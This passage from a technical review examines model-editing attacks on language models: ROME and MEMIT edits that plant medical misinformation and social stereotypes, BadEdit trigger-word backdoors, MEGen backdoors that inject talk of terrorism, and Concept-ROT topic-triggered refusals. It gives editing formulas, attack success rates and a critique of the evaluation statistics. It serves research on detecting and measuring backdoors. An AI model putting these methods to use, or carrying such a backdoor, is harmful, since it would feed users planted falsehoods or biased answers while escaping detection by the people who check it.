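| ROME, Vicuna | 75 | 47 | 49 | 80 | 61 | 13 |
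| ROME, average | 73.6 | 48.6 | 50.4 | 65.2 | 47.6 | 15.6 |
| Fine-tuning, average | 60.2 | 44.6 | 48.6 | 50.6 | 36.6 | 31.6 |
| In-context, average | 92.2 | 76.8 | 84.8 | 88.6 | 82.8 | 53.4 |

ROME planted most of the false statements, but its success rate on the commonsense ones fell by about a third when the question was reworded. Chen and colleagues conclude that long-tail misinformation is harder to plant than commonsense misinformation, but for ROME, nearly all of the difference comes from the alias questions. On direct questions, ROME succeeded more often with the long-tail claims in Alpaca and Vicuna, and its average success rates on reworded questions are almost equal for the two types. Some of the scientific aliases are also imprecise. The alias for "tachyons" is "hypothetical particles", and a planted falsehood about tachyons need not extend to hypothetical particles in general.

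A planted fact can also affect a model's answers to questions that aren't about that fact. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, used rank-one edits to plant 1,025 false biomedical statements in GPT-J and other models. When they asked about other aspects of the same topic, the answers moved measurably closer in meaning to the false statement. After they planted the claim that aspirin treats cancer, the model wrote more about genes, cells and chemotherapy. But when they planted statements aimed at questions from the US medical licensing exam, Llama 3 changed its answer to only 36% of them.

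### One biased sentence, many groups

Chen and colleagues then planted stereotypes using *BBQ* (2021), a set of questions about social bias in which the model can always answer that it does not know. In one item, a girl and a boy are new to a maths class, and the model is asked for the gender of the poor performer. The text doesn't contain this information, so the right answer is "unknown", but the edit replaces that answer with "female".

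The edited models usually gave the planted answer. After editing with ROME, Llama 3 gave it on 92% of direct questions about gender, up from 44%, and on 100% of those about race, up from 14.8%. When the questions were reworded, every model still gave the planted answer about race at least 85% of the time. The gender edits were less reliable on reworded questions, where Mistral v0.1 and Vicuna gave the planted answer only 24% of the time.

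They also tested whether one such edit changed answers about other people. For each of five kinds of bias, they planted five sentences in Llama 3, one at a time, and averaged the results. Their bias score is the percentage of questions that the model answered with anything other than "unknown".

| Planted with ROME | Gender | Race | Religion | Sexual orientation | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
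| Nothing | 63.8 | 29.6 | 68.0 | 59.9 | 78.7 |
| Gender stereotype | 86.4 | 51.1 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 77.6 |
| Race stereotype | 89.6 | 60.7 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 80.0 |
| Religion stereotype | 86.4 | 50.4 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 69.6 |
| Sexual orientation stereotype | 81.6 | 44.4 | 73.6 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| Disability stereotype | 74.4 | 43.0 | 69.6 | 76.8 | 72.0 |

Editing one sentence about gender into a model raised its race score by more than 20 points. In one published example, the edit inserted the claim that secretaries are women into Llama 3. Chen and colleagues then described a scene in which an African American person and a Roma person were in a shop when the police arrived, and asked the model for the race of the clothing thief. The model answered "Unknown" before the edit and "Black" after it.

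The test sets are small. There are 27 race questions, so the rise is about six more answers that name a group, from 8 to an average of nearly 14. The rise also varied widely with the sentence planted (standard deviation 11.6 points). Still, every kind of edit raised the scores for gender, race, religion and sexual orientation, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear that the model became more prejudiced. Chen and colleagues' score counts an answer as biased whether it follows the stereotype or contradicts it. BBQ's original score separates the two, as *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) explains. For questions without enough information, it is

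$$s = (1 - a)(2b - 1)$$

where $a$ is the share of "unknown" answers and $b$ is the share of the remaining answers that follow the stereotype. Suppose exactly half of Llama 3's committed answers follow the stereotype, both before and after the edit. Then $b = 0.5$ and the original score stays at zero, while Chen and colleagues' score rises from 29.6 to 51.1.

The edit may therefore have mainly taught the model to stop answering "unknown". Each edit replaced that answer with the name of a group, so the planted vector probably points away from "unknown" as well as towards, say, "female". If part of it also affects other questions with the same wording ("What race is...?"), the model will name a group more often there too. The disability column fits this account. The published examples in that category use a different question, whether a person "is considered to have a disability", and the scores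 there moved in both directions, with even an edit that planted a stereotype about disability lowering the disability score.

In-context editing, which put the gender stereotype in the prompt instead of the weights, left the race score at 29.6, so the stereotype's presence there was not enough to raise it. (The comparison is imperfect, because in-context editing also planted the stereotype less successfully in Llama 3.) Fine-tuning one layer raised the score to 54.1, so the spread is not specific to ROME's formula. Scoring the same answers with BBQ's formula would help to settle the matter, as would replacing "unknown" in a question that has nothing to do with social groups, but the published results include neither test. A model that names a thief without evidence has become worse under either explanation, but only a shift towards stereotyped answers would show that prejudice had spread.

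Other studies partly support a wider spread. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) edited biographical facts and then asked about other people who already had the new attribute. After MEMIT edits, the most affected of their five models became less confident in the true facts for 33% of the tested combinations of racial group and property. This shows that an edit can affect people it did not target, but not that it makes the model more likely to accuse them. Edits to a person's gender, usually from male to female, also changed how GPT-J described that person. It called one physicist "a female cat", and human judges found significantly more sexism in the descriptions after the edits than before.

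Edits meant to remove stereotypes, by contrast, generalize too little. In *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing* (2024), ROME and MEMIT corrected the target sentence more than 90% of the time but did poorly on sentences that expressed the same thing differently. An edit can evidently miss close paraphrases of its target and still change answers to questions about something else, so what it affects does not depend simply on similarity in meaning.

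### Why general benchmarks stayed level

Chen and colleagues gave Llama 3 four general tests before and after single edits. The figures are the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five edits of each kind. The last column shows the results when ROME was used for its original purpose, correcting errors.

| Test | No edit | Misinformation | Bias | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (true-or-false questions) | 62.40 | 61.12 | 61.96 | 59.92 |
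| NaturalQuestions (factual questions) | 35.81 | 35.24 | 35.88 | 35.88 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 99.60 | 99.56 | 99.56 | 99.44 |
| NLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 85.00 | 84.96 | 85.36 | 84.80 |

The harmful edits hardly changed these scores, and the largest drop followed the well-meant corrections. But two of the tests are weak measures. Random guessing would score about 50% on BoolQ. The 99.6% score on GSM8K is surprisingly high for a model of this size told not to show its working, and it makes all but large losses hard to detect.

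More importantly, none of the four tests accepts "unknown", the answer that the bias edits suppressed, as correct. The instructions for BoolQ and NLI call for "True" or "False", those for GSM8K call for a number, and NaturalQuestions has a list of correct answers. Becoming less likely to say "unknown" therefore doesn't lower a model's score on any of them. Answers to the bias questions were also easier to change, since the unedited model already named a group in many of them. A small change to the model can alter an answer when two options are nearly tied but have no effect when one is far ahead.

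Han and colleagues likewise found that perplexity did not change after their medical edits, and took this as a sign that general performance was intact. But perplexity is averaged over a whole body of text, so it can stay the same while the model gives dangerous answers about a single drug. Unchanged scores like these rule out broad damage to the abilities tested, though they can miss side effects concentrated in one subject, one form of question or one kind of answer.

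Chen and colleagues call their edits highly stealthy based on the four general tests, but on their own bias questions the edited model's scores differed from the original's by 20 points or more in some categories. A tester could notice that difference without knowing the planted sentence. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues propose a more general check, which uses a measure called KL divergence to compare the edited and unedited models' probabilities for every possible next word. It can detect a shift even when the most likely word stays the same. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the divergence on neighbouring facts was about five times as large when the prompt mentioned the edited fact as when it did not. This check requires a trusted copy of the original model, which anyone who suspected PoisonGPT could have downloaded from EleutherAI.

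## Trigger words with fixed answers: the BadEdit experiments

A planted false fact is tied to its subject, but in BadEdit, Li and colleagues made the model give one fixed answer whenever a short string appears anywhere in the input. They were the first to treat backdoor insertion as an editing problem. They also ran the controls that the PoisonGPT demonstration lacked, giving the same tests to the edited model, the original and several models backdoored by ordinary training. In the abstract of their 2024 ICLR paper, they wrote that "the model's overarching performance remains uncompromised". Their results show a very small loss, but several of the tests could not have detected a moderate one.

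### One trigger, fifteen keys

A single ROME edit is too narrow for a trigger word, because the trigger's key changes with the surrounding words. In the two-dimensional example from the discussion of leakage, ordinary text varies a lot along the first direction and little along the second, with $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$. Suppose the trigger produces the key $(1, 5)$ in one review and $(-8, 1)$ in another. If the editor applies ROME to the first key, the second receives only 0.20 of the planted change, and the backdoor would probably fail there. A different edit can give both keys the full change, but it must respond strongly to the first direction, which ordinary text uses heavily. The root-mean-square leak onto ordinary text then rises from 0.20 to 1.00. Real keys have thousands of entries, so an editor has far more room to find something that all versions of the trigger share. Still,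 each extra context the edit must cover leaves less freedom to limit side effects on ordinary text.

Li and colleagues start from fifteen ordinary examples of a task. They copy each one, insert the trigger at a random position and replace the right answer with the planted one. Each copy supplies its own key, taken at the trigger's position, and its own value, which they find by searching for a vector that makes the planted answer likely. The untouched originals supply a second set of pairs that lead to the correct answers. The change to each edited matrix is the sum of two terms:

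$$\Delta = R_b K_b^\top \left(C + K_b K_b^\top\right)^{-1} + R_c K_c^\top \left(C + K_c K_c^\top\right)^{-1}$$

Here $K_b$ holds the trigger's keys, and $R_b$ holds the changes still needed in their outputs. $K_c$ and $R_c$ hold the same for the clean examples, and $C$ is the covariance of ordinary keys. Each term is MEMIT's batch formula.

The clean term pushes clean outputs towards the correct answers, but doesn't guarantee that they stay where they were. The trigger term and the clean term each have their own inverse, so neither is adjusted for the other's keys. Any effect the trigger term has on a clean review therefore remains when the clean term adds its own push. Li and colleagues ran into the effect of the clean term's push with film reviews, where their clean examples were all positive. They left some out so that the model would not overfit to the answer "Positive".

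A clean score on the edited task therefore reflects both any damage from the trigger and anything the model learned from the clean examples. Li and colleagues published tests with different layers, triggers and numbers of examples, but none without the clean term, so their results cannot separate the two effects. Scores on unrelated tasks do not have this problem.

### Four tasks and two main models

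The main experiments used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Li and colleagues planted backdoors for four tasks:

- SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The planted answer is "Negative".
- AGNews asks which of four topics a news item belongs to. The planted answer is "Sports".
- From CounterFact they took statements about people's mother tongues. The planted answer is "Hungarian".
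- ConvSent asks for the model's opinion of a person or thing. The planted reply begins by saying that the model doesn't like it.

The BadEdit experiments tested the two classification tasks zero-shot (no worked examples in the prompt) and few-shot (a handful of examples). They also tested models with the SST-2 backdoor on two question-answering tests, CoQA and zsRE, to check for damage on other tasks. The table gives clean performance before and after the edit, and the attack success rate, all in percent.

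| Test | GPT-2 XL, clean | GPT-2 XL, success | GPT-J, clean | GPT-J, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, zero-shot | 57.80 → 57.80 | 100.0 | 64.22 → 64.33 | 100.0 |
| SST-2, few-shot | 86.12 → 86.08 | 100.0 | 92.66 → 92.55 | 100.0 |
| AGNews, zero-shot | 51.88 → 52.22 | 99.95 | 61.48 → 62.53 | 100.0 |
| AGNews, few-shot | 61.23 → 60.91 | 100.0 | 68.90 → 68.87 | 99.95 |
| CounterFact, accuracy | 42.41 → 41.82 | 99.84 | 44.53 → 45.45 | 99.97 |
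| CoQA, exact match | 44.50 → 44.30 | – | 55.60 → 55.50 | – |
| zsRE, accuracy | 34.10 → 34.09 | – | 38.88 → 38.57 | – |

On ConvSent, which has no right answers to score, the backdoor worked on 96.40% of triggered questions in GPT-2 XL and 96.92% in GPT-J. The unedited models gave the planted kind of reply to 5% to 7% of the same questions. On the other three tasks they gave the planted answer less than 0.5% of the time, so nearly all of the success belongs to the edit. (Most of it also survived further training on clean data.)

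On the edited tasks, some clean scores rose and others fell, as they would if the true change were close to zero or if the clean examples had taught the model a little. On CoQA and zsRE, all four scores fell, by 0.01 to 0.31 points. But CoQA's other measure, which gives credit for partly correct answers, rose slightly in GPT-2 XL, from 55.90 to 56.16.

Li and colleagues also used CounterFact to check for leakage more directly, by counting how often the model gave the true language a higher probability than "Hungarian" when the trigger was absent. The share was 98.85% in GPT-2 XL both before and after the edit, and fell from 99.14% to 99.02% in GPT-J. These results rule out a large general shift towards "Hungarian", but a small shift could go undetected where the true language was much more probable.

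### The same score twice

The most striking entry in the table is the first, where accuracy is 57.80% both before and after the edit. SST-2's validation set has 872 sentences, according to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, so both versions of GPT-2 XL got 504 of them right.

How much does that tell us about other film reviews? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error of its score is

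$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.578 \times 0.422}{872}} \approx 0.017$$

or about 1.7 percentage points. For the difference between two models tested on separate samples, the standard error is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.4 points. On that calculation, a tie would be compatible with a true loss or gain of up to 4.6 points, at the usual 95% level.

This is too pessimistic, because both versions answered the same 872 questions. A set of unusually hard reviews would lower both scores together and leave the difference alone. The better method, a paired comparison, looks at each question in turn. Let $b$ be the number of reviews that only the original model gets right, and $c$ the number that only the edited model gets right. Miller's paired formula then becomes, almost exactly,

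$$\text{standard error of the difference} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Reviews that both versions get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the comparison. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe the standard significance test for this situation, McNemar's test, which also uses only the questions on which the two models disagree. When the two versions tie, $b$ and $c$, the counts of reviews that only one version gets right, are equal, and the precision depends entirely on how many such reviews there are.

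| Reviews on which only one version is right | Standard error (points) | 95% range around a tie (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | ±0.7 |
| 50 | 0.81 | ±1.6 |
| 200 | 1.62 | ±3.2 |
| 425 (as if the versions were unrelated) | 2.37 | ±4.6 |

The edited model differs only slightly from the original, so the true number is probably near the top of the table. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many thousands of pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is typically about as large as the standard error of a single score, which here would be 1.7 points. Wang expects it to be much smaller when the two models are closely related. But Li and colleagues published only the totals, so the tie could mean that every answer stayed the same, or that the edit broke 50 answers and happened to repair 50 others.

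Even with 872 identical answers, the edit might still change a small share of answers to reviews of this kind, up to 0.34%. This is because an event that never occurs in $n$ independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about $3/n$, again at the 95% level. For comparison, Card and colleagues estimated that researchers could use SST-2's separate test set of 1,821 sentences to reliably detect differences of about one point between the best models of 2020.

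The same caution applies to CoQA, partly because it asks several questions about each passage, so a model that misreads a passage may get all of them wrong. Miller found that ignoring such groups can understate the standard error by a factor of three. A paired comparison that accounts for the groups would show whether the 0.2-point fall in GPT-2 XL is more than noise. In the later experiments on autonomous editing, Liu and colleagues did compare the two versions item by item, on seven multiple-choice tests, and also measured perplexity.

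### A model that mostly answered "Positive"

GPT-2 XL's low score on the zero-shot SST-2 test is a bigger weakness than the test's size. The model scored only 7 points above the 50.9% that *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner* (2021) reports for giving every review the more common answer.

Li and colleagues' figures suggest that, before the edit, the model answered "Positive" for about 93% of the validation sentences. The set has 444 positive sentences and 428 negative ones, and the model classified 504 correctly. Its attack success rate was 0.00%. If they measured that rate on positive sentences, as is usual, the model never called a positive sentence negative, so it got all 444 of those right and only 60 of the negative ones.

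This limits how much damage the test could detect. If the edit had destroyed GPT-2 XL's ability to judge sentiment and left it answering "Positive" every time, its score would have fallen by only 6.9 points, to 50.92%. Leakage would also be hard to see, because the planted answer is "Negative" and the model was already wrong on 368 negative reviews. A slight general push towards "Negative" would correct some of those mistakes and could raise the clean score while making the model less like the original. The false-trigger rate on positive reviews would reveal this, but Li and colleagues did not report it.

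The few-shot results are much better evidence of BadEdit's small side effects than the exact tie. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-2 XL scored 86.12% and GPT-J 92.66% before editing, so both scores had plenty of room to fall. They fell by 0.04 and 0.11 points, respectively.

### Short replies that resemble the original

Li and colleagues tested generated text only through ConvSent. They compared the edited and unedited models' replies to questions without the trigger, using a token-based similarity score and software that rates how positive or negative a text is. The similarity was 97.83% for GPT-2 XL and 95.59% for GPT-J, and sentiment changed by 0.63% and 1.88%, respectively.

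The experiment limited replies to 30 tokens, or roughly two sentences. Problems such as repetition and loss of coherence often take longer than that to appear. The experiment also did not measure perplexity, either on the replies or on ordinary text, so it provides little evidence about the model's writing in general. A reply that closely matches the original has presumably kept the original's fluency, so similarity is a reasonable measure for these particular questions.

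However, the ConvSent questions favoured the edit. The edit's clean examples used the unedited model's own replies as the correct answers, which pushed the model towards its old replies on this kind of question. A high similarity score there is partly a result of this. Similarity on an unrelated kind of prompt, such as a request for a story, would be a fairer test of how the backdoor affected the model's prose.

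### The comparison with ordinary training

Li and colleagues compared BadEdit with three ways of training a backdoor into the model: updating every weight, updating only some layers, and logit anchoring, which updates every weight but penalises departures from the original model's outputs. In the main comparison, all three received the same fifteen examples as BadEdit, and they did badly. On GPT-2 XL, two of them scored 50.92% on zero-shot SST-2, which is what a model gets by calling every review positive. On GPT-J, training all the weights cut the share of CounterFact statements for which the model gave the true language a higher probability than "Hungarian" from 99.14% to 14.21%.

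Fifteen examples are far too few to train billions of weights, and Li and colleagues suspected overfitting. They therefore repeated the comparison with all 67,349 SST-2 training sentences, half of them poisoned. Every backdoor inserted by training then worked on at least 98% of triggered inputs. The table shows the results on the unrelated tests.

| Method and number of examples | GPT-2 XL, CoQA | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-J, CoQA | GPT-J, zsRE |
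|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 44.50 | 34.10 | 55.60 | 38.88 |
| Training all weights, 15 | 33.40 | 28.82 | 37.50 | 24.84 |
| Training all weights, 67,349 | 31.60 | 27.97 | 40.20 | 31.37 |
| Training some layers, 15 | 39.10 | 32.41 | 35.70 | 21.29 |
| Training some layers, 67,349 | 37.90 | 31.07 | 41.40 | 24.81 |
| Logit anchoring, 15 | 34.63 | 30.37 | 36.73 | 25.16 |
| Logit anchoring, 67,349 | 33.40 | 28.86 | 44.10 | 27.07 |
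| BadEdit, 15 | 44.30 | 34.09 | 55.50 | 38.57 |

Training on more data slightly increased the damage in GPT-2 XL and reduced it in GPT-J. But even the best of the trained GPT-J models lost 11.5 points on CoQA, while the model edited with BadEdit lost 0.1. So the small number of examples does not explain why editing did so much less damage than training.

The choice of training data might explain the loss, since all three methods trained the model on one narrow task. Li and colleagues did not train a model on only the clean SST-2 sentences, which would have shown how much of the loss came from the narrow task. They also did not mix general text into the training data, as a careful attacker might. Their results show that editing damages the model far less than narrow fine-tuning does, but they don't establish whether it does less damage than every way of training in a backdoor.

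### Other models and different wording

Li and colleagues applied BadEdit to three newer models and reported the results in an appendix. The table gives the attack success rate, then the drop in clean accuracy.

| Model | SST-2 | AGNews | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 100.0, down 0.74% | 98.38, down 0.02% | 97.80, down 3.17% |
| Llama-2-7B | 97.55, down 0.61% | 98.86, down 0.01% | 91.59, down 2.29% |
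| Llama-2-13B | 98.69, down 1.63% | 96.33, down 0.14% | 96.80, down 1.12% |

All nine clean scores fell. If the edits had no real effect, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and the chance of all nine falling would be about 1 in 512 if the results were independent. They are not fully independent, so the true odds are somewhat less extreme. These drops are better evidence that the edits slightly reduce clean performance than anything in the main results. Their exact size is uncertain because the appendix does not give the starting scores. Elsewhere in the paper, the same notation means a relative drop. If it does here too, a 3.17% drop from a score in the forties would be only about 1.4 points.

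With 5 to 11 examples, the backdoor worked considerably more often in GPT-2 XL than in the larger Llama-2-13B, although 15 were enough for both. Li and colleagues infer that larger models need more examples, but they compared only three models from two families, so the difference could equally come from how the models were built.

When Li and colleagues edited different layers of GPT-2 XL, the backdoor's success rate was close to 100% across a broad band of middle layers and lower near either end. Clean accuracy on SST-2 barely changed whichever layer they edited. The wide range of workable layers fits Hase and colleagues' finding that factual edits work at many layers, including ones where tracing finds little sign of the fact. Li and colleagues also tried common English words as triggers, which worked somewhat less often. They did not report clean scores for those edits, though the leakage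 formula suggests they would do more damage.

In an appendix experiment, Li and colleagues changed the labels at test time, including the planted answer, so that the model had to choose "Bad" instead of "Negative" for an unfavourable review. The attack's success rate on zero-shot SST-2 fell from 100% to 61.49% in GPT-2 XL and 58.33% in GPT-J. On AGNews, where "Athlete" replaced "Sports", it fell to 95.90% in GPT-2 XL and 73.03% in GPT-J.

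If the trigger had made the model judge the review to be unfavourable, changing the label should have made little difference. The large drop suggests that the edit mostly linked the trigger to a particular word, as one would expect from a method that searches for a vector to make that word likely. Some of the effect carried over to "Bad", perhaps because the model represents the two words similarly. It is hard to say how much, because Li and colleagues don't report how often the unedited model answers "Bad" to the same reviews.

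Rewording the prompt reduced the attack's success rate less. The rate fell by about 7 points on zero-shot SST-2 in both models, and by 18 points on AGNews in GPT-J, which is much too large a drop to be sampling error. Li and colleagues call the drops statistically insignificant because they average less than 5%, but a low average doesn't establish that.

### An independent repeat

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), a separate group, reran BadEdit with its original settings for *BackdoorLLM*, their benchmark of backdoor attacks. On GPT-2 XL they confirmed the main result, with zero-shot success rates of 99.54% on SST-2 and 98.63% on AGNews. The attack was much weaker on newer chat models, with rates of 88.57% and 85.86% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 60.69% and 57.00% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

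The trigger itself contributed even less. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the planted answer on SST-2 48.07% of the time without the trigger, so adding it raised the rate by less than 13 points. When the task was to make open-ended replies negative, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave negative replies slightly less often with the trigger (40.52%) than without it (45.47%).

Li, Huang and colleagues conclude that larger, instruction-tuned models resist this kind of attack. They suggest, without testing it, that redundancy among the models' weights makes the right key-value pairs harder to find. But they kept settings chosen for GPT models, so the edit may have been a poor fit for the Llama models. The original team reached 97.55% on SST-2 with the base version of Llama-2-7B after adapting the edit to it. Chat training could also matter, but neither group compared the base and chat versions of one model under the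 same settings.

They also treat the high rates without a trigger as a sign that the backdoor is easy to notice. On SST-2 this does not follow if they counted all reviews, because 49% of the reviews are negative and an accurate classifier would answer "Negative" about that often. Their replication tests whether BadEdit works, but they did not report how the edits affected performance on unrelated tasks.

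All of these models are old and small by the standards of late 2026. OpenAI released GPT-2 XL in 2019, GPT-J appeared in 2021, and the largest model either group attacked with BadEdit has 13 billion weights. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only simple tasks and triggers, not long documents, extended generation, or triggers made of whole sentences or hidden grammatical patterns. BadEdit's near-zero losses are therefore results for one-word and one-phrase answers from models that could hardly distinguish good film reviews from bad ones without worked examples in the prompt.

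## Longer outputs and triggers defined by topic

BadEdit's triggers were short strings, and its planted answers were a word or a phrase. Researchers have since planted backdoors that add whole passages or respond to any question about a subject. These more complex backdoors lowered the models' scores only slightly on most of the usual tests, probably because the edit has to supply only a small part of the behaviour. The model writes most of the passage itself, and it could already recognise the subject before the edit. An edit has to supply more when the model must reproduce an exact text token by token. This explanation rests on comparing different studies, because none of the experiments varies the complexity of a backdoor while holding the model, the method and the tests constant.

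### A planted opening that the model continues

In MEGen, Qiu and colleagues plant an opening phrase, and the model generates the rest of the passage. The trigger is an ordinary word in the instructions that precede a text. When the word is present, the edited model is meant to carry out the task and also bring up terrorism. Given a film review to classify, it labelled the sentiment and then began discussing terrorist organisations. Asked to summarise a news story about a retired baseball player, it called him dangerous and wrote that he should be arrested. In some replies it omitted the planted phrase and wrote about terrorist attacks in different words.

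The edit has a much narrower target than this. It is a batch edit over several layers, like BadEdit's, and its new values are chosen only to make one four-word phrase likely. Because a language model generates each token from the text before it, a few planted words can steer everything that follows.

The search minimises the negative log-probability of the planted text, which splits into one term per token:

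$$-\log P(o_1,\dots,o_n \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log P(o_t \mid x, o_1,\dots,o_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the input and $o_1,\dots,o_n$ are the planted tokens. As an invented example, suppose the unedited model gives the first token of a natural phrase a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the next four probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, given the tokens before them. The terms are then 9.2, 1.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5, or 12.5 in all, and the first token accounts for almost three-quarters of the total. For an arbitrary string of five tokens, each as improbable as the first, the total is 46. An edit that plants a natural phrase therefore mostly has to raise the probability of the first token, but to plant an arbitrary string it has to raise the probability of every token substantially.

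Qiu and colleagues tested MEGen on five tasks with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Three used datasets from the BadEdit experiments (SST-2, AGNews and CounterFact), and the other two were summarising news stories and identifying the names of people, places and organisations in a text. They repeated two of the tasks on two other models. In the 2024 preprint, the planted content appeared for more than 90% of triggered inputs in most settings. Few-shot AGNews was the main exception, with success rates from 66.7% to 98.6% depending on the number of samples used in the edit. The false-trigger rate never exceeded 1.4% and was mostly below 0.5%. The table shows some of the preprint's results. They are percentages, except for the summaries' ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. The ranges cover edits made with 5 to 30 samples.

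| Model and task | Clean score before | Clean score after | Attack success | False triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, summaries | 28.01 | 26.97–27.62 | 91.6–98.0 | 0.6–1.4 |
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat, SST-2 | 89.90 | 70.75 | 99.77 | 0.45 |
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat, CounterFact | 42.44 | 41.94 | 83.08 | 0.00 |
| InternLM-7B, SST-2 | 89.79 | 88.76 | 90.71 | 0.00 |
| InternLM-7B, CounterFact | 37.63 | 37.63 | 93.89 | 0.00 |

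The edits lowered summary scores slightly but consistently. ROUGE-1 fell by 0.4 to 1.0 points, and ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, fell from 8.78 to between 8.06 and 8.42. False triggers can explain less than half of the drop in ROUGE-1 for each edit. One edit, for example, had a false-trigger rate of 1.4%. If all of those summaries had turned into talk of terrorism and scored zero, ROUGE-1 would have dropped by 0.4 points, but it dropped by 1.0. Most of the loss must therefore come from slight changes to summaries that look normal. Those summaries may not be worse to read, because ROUGE only counts overlapping words and can penalise a good paraphrase.

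The SST-2 result for Baichuan2 is much harder to dismiss. The score fell from 89.90% to 70.75%, by far the largest drop in the table, yet Qiu and colleagues describe the attack as working well on this model and do not discuss the loss. A misprint seems unlikely, because the two scores, truncated to two decimal places, correspond to exactly 784 and 617 correct answers on SST-2's 872 validation sentences, and a score with a wrong digit would usually not match any whole number of sentences. So the edit probably did make the model misclassify 167 more reviews. Further training on SST-2 erased the difference, with the edited and unedited models both scoring 96.55%.

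The false-trigger rate in the same test was only 0.45%. The edited Baichuan2 mostly got reviews wrong without producing the planted content, and the false-trigger rate doesn't measure that kind of damage. InternLM lost about one point on the same task with the same number of editing samples, so the same method can be nearly harmless to one 7-billion-weight model and seriously harm another.

The remaining tasks are less informative. On few-shot AGNews, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored about 46% after an edit made with 10 samples and 41.6% after edits made with 15 or more. These scores are more than four points apart, so at least one of the edits must have changed the model's score by about two points or more, although Qiu and colleagues report only minor deviations on this test. Accuracy on CounterFact rose by about a point. The scores for finding names also rose in most categories, but the unedited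 model had scored only between 1.7 and 15.5, so they had little room to fall.

Qiu and colleagues also had another language model write 100 versions of the instructions for SST-2 and for AGNews, and the success rates averaged 99.23% and 94.52%. Each version received its own trigger and its own edit, so the results show that the method adapts easily to a new instruction. They don't show whether a single backdoor still works when a user phrases the request in a way the attacker did not expect. A trigger in a fixed sentence also produces a less varied key than a string inserted anywhere in a film review, so MEGen's task may have been easier than BadEdit's in this respect, even though its output is richer.

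### A direction that stands for a subject

*Concept-ROT* (Grimes, Christiani and colleagues, 2024) used a topic as the trigger and kept the output as simple as possible. It edited chat models to answer "No." and stop whenever a question was about a chosen subject, such as computer science, ancient civilisations or pop culture. No particular word is needed, so two questions about chemistry should both get this reply even if they share no content words.

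One might expect a whole subject to need far more keys than the fifteen that BadEdit used for a single string. Grimes and colleagues use one, and insert it with a single ROME edit. This is possible because many studies have found that language models represent concepts as directions. By the time the model reaches the end of a question, the vector at the last position contains a component that is large when the question concerns chemistry and small when it does not, along with components for everything else about the question. Because the edited matrix is linear, it handles each component separately:

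$$Wk = W(k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_n) = Wk_1 + Wk_2 + \dots + Wk_n$$

If $k_1$ is the component for chemistry, the edit can change what the matrix returns for $k_1$ and leave the other terms nearly alone.

To find the direction, Grimes and colleagues collect the keys that 50 questions on the subject produce at the same position. The simpler version takes the average of these keys. The other version pairs each question with one of 50 questions on different subjects, subtracts the off-topic key from the on-topic one, and takes the direction along which the differences vary most. The subtraction should remove whatever all questions share, such as their phrasing as questions. In both versions, the model learned to recognise the subject during its original training, and the edit only changes what the model does when it recognises it.

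### Why the response comes in degrees

A word is either in the text or not, but a question can be more or less about chemistry. Let $d$ be the topic direction and let the edit use the key $k_* = s\,d$, where the editor chooses the scale $s$. Putting this into the leakage factor for a ROME edit gives

$$\ell(k) = \frac{a(k)}{s}, \qquad a(k) = \frac{d^\top C^{-1} k}{d^\top C^{-1} d}$$

where $a(k)$ measures how much of the topic direction a question's key contains, after the usual correction for ordinary text. A question with twice the score receives twice the planted change. The edited matrix has no threshold at which the backdoor switches on. The layers above it turn this sliding scale into something close to a yes or no, because the model either finds "No." the most likely reply or does not.

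Grimes and colleagues normally set $s$ to the average score of the on-topic questions, so that a typical one receives the full planted vector. A larger $s$ gives every question a smaller share of it, and only those with unusually high scores still trigger the backdoor.

An invented example shows what the editor gains and loses. In it, one question in a hundred is on the topic. On-topic questions score 2 on average and other questions score 0.5, with both sets of scores normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The model answers "No." whenever it receives at least 70% of the planted vector.

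| Scale $s$ | Share of the vector an average on-topic question receives | On-topic questions that trigger | Off-topic questions that trigger | Off-topic share of all triggered replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 88% | 3.6% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 42% | 0.07% | 14% |
| 4 | 50% | 5% | under 0.001% | 0.4% |

At the lowest scale, most questions on the chosen topic trigger the backdoor, but four out of five of the replies it corrupts are to off-topic questions, because those are much more common. Raising the scale to 3 halves the number of on-topic questions that trigger it and eliminates nearly all of the off-topic ones. It also reduces the disturbance to questions that never trigger the backdoor, since their share of the planted vector shrinks in the same proportion.

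Gemma-7B, a Google model, behaved this way when Grimes and colleagues raised the scale in two steps for its computer science backdoor. Fewer questions triggered the backdoor each time, and those that still did had the highest scores. At the normal scale, most failures occurred where the scores of on-topic and off-topic questions overlapped. The model answered some low-scoring on-topic questions normally and refused to answer some high-scoring off-topic ones. Grimes and colleagues conclude that the limiting factor is the quality of the direction, not the edit. Some of the scatter could also arise because they plot the plain inner product of the key and the direction, while the edit responds to the version corrected by $C^{-1}$, which can rank questions differently.

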